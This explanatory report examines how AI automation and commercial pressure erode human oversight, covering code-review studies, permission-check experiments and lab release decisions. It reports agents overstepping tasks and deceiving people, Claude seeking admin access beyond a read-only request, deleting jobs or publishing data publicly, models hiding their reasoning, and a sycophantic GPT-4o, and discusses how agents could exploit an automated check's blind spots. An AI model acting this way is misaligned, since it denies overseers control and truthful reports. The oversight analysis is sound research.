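Agents now also run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. When researchers intervene, they also check the work. As the agents improve, researchers will intervene less often, and some of these checks will disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

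The same may be true of asking colleagues for help. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions OpenAI teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and now ask Claude. These conversations gave a second person a chance to see the work, though nobody designed them as safety checks.

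People are left mostly with judging which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

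Human judgement also still looks better than the models' in at least one test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a model judged whether the researcher's next step or Claude's suggestion was better. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. A lab that replaced its researchers' judgement based on the first figure would be mistaken, although the models' results on that test have been improving.

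### Dangers before release

A lab starts saving labour with a new model as soon as its own staff can use it, which may be months before any customer can. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that tests done just before release therefore come too late for some risks. Before release, someone may steal a powerful model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research. METR recommended that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and tell the public more about unreleased models.

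In its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR found it plausible that the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 episodes of misbehaviour from various settings. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. None of the 44 involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence, so people can still find out what happened by reading the records, which is a good reason to keep reading them.

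Labs sometimes have weaker safeguards on the models they use internally than on those they release to the public. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that labs had not always deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan said this may have been a factor in some recent incidents but did not say which. Anthropic has said that when its models broke into three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

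Saving labour gives firms a reason to turn safeguards off in ordinary internal use. Safeguards interrupt people, and the staff who get the most work out of a model lose the most time to interruptions. But saving labour doesn't explain every case, since some tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, need the safeguards off.

Anthropic has described three actions by Claude that an automated check stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to get full administrative control. A model with wide permissions can take actions like these without being malicious if nobody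 is reading each step.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

A firm could keep its human checkers and still lose most of the benefit of having them. Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. Automation leaves people with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and makes them worse at both.

People struggle to monitor an automated system because little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. People also struggle to take over, because skills fade without use and someone who hasn't been doing the work doesn't know its current state. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it manually, but the next generation can't. More fundamentally,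 if a firm brought in the machine because it decides better than people do, a person can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge calls checking them "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

A more reliable agent may improve safety less than expected. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 100 actions and its supervisor catches 80% of them. One error in every 500 actions gets through. A new version errs only once in 500 actions, but the supervisor gets bored and catches only 20% of the errors. Now one error in every 625 actions gets through. The agent errs one-fifth as often, but the rate of uncaught errors falls by only 20%. If the firm also uses the agent ten times as much, eight times as many errors get through as before.

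Anthropic measured something close to this boredom. Its programming tool, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before taking many kinds of action. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

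People also miss errors when they do look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

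Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes) as on those where they didn't (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time went on the repair, but the difference suggests that a firm that pushes reviewers to work faster will miss more defects. A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for differences in task difficulty, though these numbers are small.

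Better displays may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of what an agent had done and assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

### What happens to AI-written code in practice

Public software projects leave records of who reviewed changes to their code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, which others can review before the change is accepted. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had been reviewed only by AI.

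In projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people reviewed similar shares of each, about 30% of the agents' and about 31% of the humans' (calculated from the paper's counts). Some developers may also have checked code without leaving a record. However, about a quarter of human reviewers' comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written code.

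Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have been getting better, which would have given reviewers good reason to relax, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality.

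Across projects, however, human review of agent-written code has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. This is the best evidence against the idea that making code easier to produce always reduces checking. Developers seem to have trusted the agents too much at first and then changed their minds.

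Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the person who told the agent to write it counts as a reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author. That person was the only one who looked at 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent among human-written ones. Someone who asked for a feature and wants it finished is probably a less critical reviewer than a colleague, though their review is better than none.

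AI-written code can also take more work per change to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In the example above, that would lengthen the check from 20 hours to about 22 and reduce the overall speedup from AI from 3.6 times to 3.3. The longer check would also give a manager slightly more reason to cut it.

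### Firms that buy AI to cut costs

A lab usually spends its savings on doing more, but a firm that buys AI to cut costs may want the same output from fewer people. For example, a department might have 80 staff who process claims and 20 who check them. If AI allows 8 people to do the processing, the firm can let the other 72 go, which leaves 28 staff, 20 of them checkers. If the finance director asks for more cuts the following year, they may fall on the checkers because most of the remaining wages go to them, even if the director thinks checking is useful.

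Buyers may also underestimate how much checking they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm that chose between them on accuracy could easily end up with too few reviewers.

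So far, many firms have kept people closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. This may change as customers hand over longer tasks, which leave people with more output to check at once. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual Codex users sampled in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

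Figures from companies that sell programming tools suggest that some buyers are cutting back on code review, although the sellers benefit if customers worry. Nijat's *The Review Bottleneck* reports that in Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers, pull requests merged without any review, human or automated, had risen 31.3%. LeadDev reports that CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-written pull requests and 6.45 in human ones. If both findings hold more widely, firms are leaving more code unreviewed even though AI-written code needs more review.

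Cutting labour costs can also leave fewer people able to check AI's work in the future. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the seven self-described advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, though these groups are very small. People usually become advanced by doing the work for years. A firm that hires fewer beginners because AI does their jobs saves money immediately, but in a decade it may have few people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

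### When cheaper checks are better checks

Less human checking does not always mean less oversight, although the argument so far assumes it does. In Anthropic's permission experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people caught only 6 that it had allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, but would have interrupted people constantly.

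Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers in August 2026. It has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the tool and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Some of the other evidence is also weaker than the controlled experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, but the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap in the controlled experiment is wide enough that it would probably remain even if the results were considerably biased. At the payroll company Gusto, constant requests had been leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so without an automated check they would often have had none.

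The bottleneck can also give firms a reason to improve oversight. When checking takes 71% of a job, a tool that speeds it up is worth more than almost any other improvement. Suppose such a tool halves the checking time and people using it still find eight errors in ten. The job is 5.6 times faster than before AI, the same speed as if the firm had halved checking time without the tool, but 11 errors get through per 100 hours instead of 22.

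Machine-checked proofs could do better still. A programmer or an AI writes a mathematical proof that a piece of software has some property, such as never showing one customer another's data. A small checking program accepts the proof only if every step is valid, however long the proof is. A person then has to read the description of the property instead of thousands of lines of code. If that cut the checking from 20 hours to 2, the job would be ten times faster than before AI, and the check might be stricter. Somebody still has to choose the right property, though. Software that provably never leaks data may still charge the wrong price, and nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" precisely enough for a proof.

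Every copy of an automated check misses the same things, whereas two careless human reviewers tend to miss different things. When Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An agent that found an attack the check still misses, whether by accident or by trying, could use it to get past the check repeatedly.

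Whether saving labour raises or lowers oversight depends largely on how soon a firm hears about its mistakes. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second half. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the improvement. A firm whose customers complain the same day will soon learn that it has reduced a check too much, but a lab that trains a model with a hidden fault may learn nothing for months. If outsiders bear most of the harm, the lab also has less reason to look for the fault.

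Whether a check can be automated also depends on the kind of question. A program can check a million times whether a command will delete a database, because the question has a definite answer. Judging whether a research result is sound, or whether an agent should have so much access, requires someone who understands the purpose of the work. Agarwal and colleagues analysed some 3,100 blog posts and online discussions by programmers and concluded that a team's expertise and the way it organises review decide whether AI helps or harms its software. A lab can improve its oversight by automating the simple questions and giving its reviewers more time for the difficult ones. People do seem willing to use that time. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole task.

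## How commercial pressure acts on release decisions

Testers have until a new model's release date to find its problems, and they seldom choose that date. If they need another week, someone has to decide whether the extra testing is worth delaying the release. Commercial pressure can affect that decision even if nobody tells the testers to hurry.

### The steps of a release decision

OpenAI has described its steps in some detail. Other labs probably take similar steps, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies generally cover when tests must happen and how the companies will make sure they follow them.

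An update to ChatGPT begins as several improvements that engineers test separately and then combine into one candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a candidate went through in spring 2025:

| Check | What it covered | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality, usefulness | Informed the decision |
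| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | How the model felt to use | Informed the decision |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Could block a launch, though results on deception and made-up facts mostly just tracked progress |
| Tests for severe risks (most capable models only) | Help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers | Could hold up a launch until safeguards were ready |
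| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Informed the decision |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a separate process for severe risks. Harm counts as severe if it reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. Top management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability.

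A tester who finds a problem can't stop the launch alone. The finding goes to an advisory group and then to executives who also answer for sales. There is a good argument for this arrangement, because somebody has to weigh the danger against the benefits and testers mostly see the danger. But it means the same few people consider the safety concern and the launch date together, often only days before the launch.

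eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, with a review before each move to the next stage. This adds an earlier review before staff start using a model, when no customers are waiting for it yet.

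If a rival announces a competing model a week before the launch, the test results stay the same and only the cost of waiting goes up. The leaders can keep their date, or bring it forward and drop whatever testing remains. They can also release the model to a few customers, leave out the riskiest features, or announce it now and release it later. An early announcement gets some attention without exposing users to anything, but it also turns an internal target into a public promise. (OpenAI's framework has a clause on what to do when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.)

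### A date that doesn't move

When the launch date is fixed, the time left for testing is

testing time = launch date − date the model is ready

so every day that training overruns comes out of the tests. Suppose a lab plans four weeks of testing and the model arrives three weeks late. The testers have one week, although they caused none of the delay. The lab could move the launch, but by then it may have booked a venue, briefed customers and told investors.

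GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. The Washington Post investigated the launch two months later, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the launch said that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush through the tests. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests started.

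A member of the testing team gave a milder account. He agreed that the tests took a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had spent the previous weeks on rehearsals and had human testers ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

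In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it reduced the cost of acting on a bad result. Suppose testers suspect a fault that would cost the company $500 million if it is real, and postponing the launch would cost $100 million. On financial grounds alone, postponing is worthwhile only if the probability that the fault is real exceeds 20%. If launching the older version would cost only $20 million in lost sales, switching is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 4%.

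OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work. The company also promised more time in future. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates.

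The evidence that the launch date compressed the testing is strong, because OpenAI's own representative confirmed it. It is less clear why OpenAI chose that date. It presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and may well have wanted to announce first, but nobody the Post quotes mentions this. Staff expected the model to pass, and none of them claims that a longer test would have found a catastrophic danger.

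### Days where there had been months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving people days to evaluate new models, where it had once given them months. Its sources were eight staff members and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a new model that reasons at length before it answers. One o3 tester said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the change "reckless".

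As a rough check using the GPT-4 figures, if a capability took two months to discover, testers with one week would need to work almost nine times as fast to find it before launch. They might sometimes manage this, because the first people to test a new kind of system spend much of their time learning what to look for, and later testers can start from what they learned. Automation also saves time. But neither automation nor earlier testers' experience helps much with a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

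The newspaper's sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. The sources may be right about the motive, but testers don't usually attend the meetings where managers choose a release date, and eight unhappy people may not represent everyone who tested the models.

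They had two other complaints that don't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make its models more dangerous by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on specialised data, such as data on viruses. According to the report, it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers had also worked on checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete, rather than the models the public would get.

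Developers commonly test checkpoints, which helps them meet a fixed release date because the tests can start before the model is finished. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints, in some cases with safeguards removed to show what the model could do without them. The results are useful as long as nothing important changes afterwards, and OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

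OpenAI published the new version of its Preparedness Framework within days of the report. In it, the company says that it can now improve its models more often, and that this calls for automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still measure the right things. OpenAI was thus openly fitting its tests to its release schedule. This can be reasonable, since repeating a six-month study for every new model would be wasteful if each differed only slightly from the last. But the schedule is a commercial choice, and OpenAI treats it in the framework as something the testers have to adapt to.

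### When users like a model and testers don't

On 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI rolled out small changes to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement and caused no trouble when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this reward weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It suspects the other changes contributed too.

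Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the new version. Some in-house experts thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and didn't mention sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Despite the experts' concerns, OpenAI launched the new version because of the users' reactions, and a week later called that "the wrong call".

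Users may reward flattery, at least for the first few days, even though it is a fault. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured that preference more precisely. In this case OpenAI needed an assessment from someone whose job was to judge the product on grounds other than whether they liked it.

OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a rival in its account, and it could have delayed the update. The pursuit of growth could still have affected the decision by influencing what OpenAI measured. A company that wants to keep its customers tracks what they like, and when those figures are good, it can release an update without anyone arguing that sales should come before safety. This is an inference from how the process worked, so it is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than the rushed week in 2024.

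Hindsight can also make testers' doubts seem more reliable than they were, because experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off before many launches that turn out fine. To know how much weight to give such doubts, OpenAI would need a record of past ones and how often they proved right.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. When users can see a fault and the company can undo it, a quick reversal may do more good than another month of tests. But a reversal would not undo the harm if a model had already helped someone build a weapon.

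OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trial results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. The rule gives testers more power but will probably delay some harmless updates. Its value depends on whether managers follow it when a delay is expensive.

### Documents that arrive after the model

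OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the April update properly because it had expected the change to be subtle. The release notes contained too little information, so users had to work out for themselves why ChatGPT had started praising their bad ideas.

Labs usually describe a major model's tests and known weaknesses in a document called a model card or system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Before the card came out, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already tested the model's safety.

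Google followed its own rule by publishing the model card before general availability. But the company also decides which releases to label "experimental". If those releases need no card, a company in a hurry can release a model to the public and publish the card later. Critics thought Google's card had too little detail. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British legislators had accused Google of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

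A card can be late even when the tests were timely and thorough, because the staff who write it are often the ones who ran the tests, and with a launch approaching, managers may reasonably prefer that they finish testing. But outsiders can't tell whether the writing or the testing was delayed, and they can't warn anyone about a gap in the tests until people are already using the model. The three-week delay is hard to attribute to competition, because Google gave another explanation and no public record shows how it decided the timing.

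### Models held back

Labs have also restricted access to models they could have sold more widely. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, in a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing. The model could find thousands of unknown software flaws (PPC Land, 2026), which criminals could use to break into computers. Anthropic made the decision itself, before the government had any procedure for reviewing new models.

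The restriction gave defenders time to repair some of the flaws. It also cost Anthropic sales to everyone else, though nobody outside the company knows how much. The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because governments and banks took an intense interest in the model, which is good publicity for a company that sells to both. The European Commission spent weeks negotiating for access. A lab that is short of computing power also gives up less by keeping a model that needs a lot of it from the general public. Anthropic's restraint may therefore have served its commercial interests too, which doesn't mean its safety reasons were false.

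Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it explained that Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This compromise between launching and waiting lets the company sell the powerful model for most purposes while keeping it away from the most dangerous ones.

Such a safeguard usually needs a misuse classifier, a program that tries to pick out harmful requests. In an invented example, 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a strict classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 10,000 harmless requests then get worse answers than the customers paid for. A looser setting might flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 1,000, but catch only 80 dangerous ones. This would cut complaints by about 90% but let 20 dangerous requests through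 instead of 5. Commercial pressure can therefore continue to affect this setting, which customers never see, long after launch. A better classifier eases the conflict because it can catch more dangerous requests while flagging fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic has since held back models until it had better classifiers. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In the most recent example, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

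This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes delay a launch without being ordered to, and the delay is unusual because it also covered internal use. But Anthropic both made the decision and provided the account of it. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Johnson puts the delay at six weeks, but that figure may refer to a separate training delay reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A lab whose existing model is selling well also loses less by holding back the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

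### Fears about unreleased models

A week before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the next release decisions may be harder. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. The models were much more powerful than anything on sale and had proved hard to contain in tests. Some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which makes them difficult to monitor. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

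Employees who knew about the models told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. The article doesn't describe a launch in which this happened, and both companies were still holding the models back when Mills wrote. The number of sources makes it likely that the worry is widespread, but the sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than employees who aren't worried.

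OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said the company might hold back even at a cost, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That warning applies to a proposal under discussion for companies to stop selling their strongest models and use them only internally. A company could still earn money by selling products the models helped build, in fields such as science and mathematics. Keeping a model internal would remove the pressure to meet a launch date, but the company would still profit from using it quickly, and fewer outsiders could see how it was used.

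### When the government asks for a month

Since June 2026, the US government has also played a part in release decisions. President Trump had revoked an earlier order that required developers to share safety test results, saying it burdened innovation. Mythos Preview's hacking ability helped change the administration's mind. On 2 June he signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their hacking ability.

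An earlier draft of the executive order had asked for 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the president was about to sign that draft in May but postponed it after industry complained of overregulation. PPC Land names David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, among those who objected. This is one of the clearest cases of commercial pressure on the length of testing before release, though it affected the government's tests, not a lab's own.

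The industry had a lot to gain from a shorter review window. At the rate AI prices have been falling, a model could lose about 19% of its commercial value during a 30-day review and 47% during a 90-day one, though it would lose less if every lab had to wait. A longer review also delays any benefits from the model. But a 90-day window would have given reviewers enough time to find the kind of capability that GPT-4's testers discovered only after two months, and 30 days may be too short for that.

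The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences, but the government has still stopped or slowed releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, and the interruption was much larger than any caused by its own safeguards.

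On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Altman had told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information (cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The company complied with the government's request but said it opposed a permanent requirement (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*). It released the model to the public on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first American frontier model to go through such a process.

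The 13-day limited release shows that a lab can survive a short delay when the government asks for one, but not that OpenAI would have chosen to delay without being asked. The review also didn't settle whether the model was safe. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing two models' hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so they weren't quite the same as the models available to ordinary customers.

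The government had no settled procedure when it reviewed GPT-5.6. It presented one to the leading companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. According to Nolan's sources, developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. This avoids testing an early version, but reviewers then find faults when they are most expensive to fix. The rules reportedly also limit staff access to a model during the review. If those limits include the lab's own testers, the lab will have to finish its tests beforehand or skip them.

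The review is voluntary and seems to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that compete with American labs on price. Making it binding on every lab would reduce the pressure to hurry. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, argues that only careful companies will take part, because careless ones can decline without penalty. Others think the review is already too close to compulsory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

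### What would show that pressure changed a decision

Outsiders are more likely to hear about rushed launches than delayed ones. Suppose a lab makes 20 close calls, rushing ten launches and delaying ten. If angry staff tell journalists about six of the rushed launches and only one delay becomes known, rushed launches make up 86% of the public cases but only half of the actual decisions. Most delays leave nothing to report because the model comes out a month later. This imbalance may have shrunk in 2026, when labs began to announce delays, but labs choose which delays to announce and will prefer those that make them look responsible.

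A shorter test is also not necessarily a worse one, as OpenAI's rehearsals for GPT-4o suggest. Shorter testing is better evidence of pressure when the lab had planned a longer test and dropped parts that might have changed the release decision.

A lab's own files could settle much of this. The most useful records would be:

- every planned release date, with each change to it, who asked for the change and why
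- the tests the lab planned for each model and the ones it had completed on launch day
- the exact version of the model that each test used, and what changed afterwards
- the advisory group's recommendation, any objections from testers, and the leaders' written answer
- the launches the lab postponed or cancelled, with its estimate of what each delay cost

The clearest proof that commercial pressure affected a release decision would be a message in which a manager moves a launch forward because of a rival's announcement and shortens the tests without any new evidence about safety. Such a message may not exist even where the pressure was real, because managers who all know that a rival is about to launch don't need to write it down.

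Comparing many launches would avoid this problem. Suppose a lab plans 30 days of tests for each model. It completes an average of 28 days in ten launches with no rival release nearby, and 21 in ten launches that closely follow a rival's release. The seven-day difference estimates how much competition shortens testing. This estimate could still be misleading if something else, such as a large trade conference, hurries the lab and its rivals at the same time. Frontier labs also make only a few major releases a year, so collecting 20 comparable cases from one company would take years.

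The files could also show whether test results affect release decisions. They clearly do if bad results have postponed several launches. If no result has ever changed a launch date, either every model was fine or the leaders had decided before testing began. An outside evaluator working inside a lab could find out which, provided the agreement covers release planning as well as the models.

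## How safety limits are loosened step by step

A bad test result can delay a launch only if the lab has decided beforehand which results are too dangerous. The lab sets that limit itself, in its safety framework, and can change it later. Managers can sincerely intend to keep a limit when they adopt it and still find reasons to relax it a few years later.

### Why a promise gets harder to keep

Suppose a young lab promises to stop development for three months if one of its models ever becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon. At the lab's current size, each month of stopping would cost $10 million, and the founders think there is a 20% chance that any model will reach the limit. The expected cost of the promise is therefore 0.2 × 3 × $10 million, or $6 million. In return, the lab immediately gets goodwill from legislators and from researchers it wants to hire. Three years later,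 a model reaches the limit. The company has grown a hundredfold, so each month of stopping would now cost $1 billion, and the lab is certain to bear that cost if it keeps the promise. The total would be $3 billion, 500 times the expected cost when the founders made the promise.

Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that was best for the firm when it was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out. This can happen without anyone having lied. The people deciding may not be the ones who promised, since a company that grows a hundredfold takes on managers and investors who never agreed to the stop.

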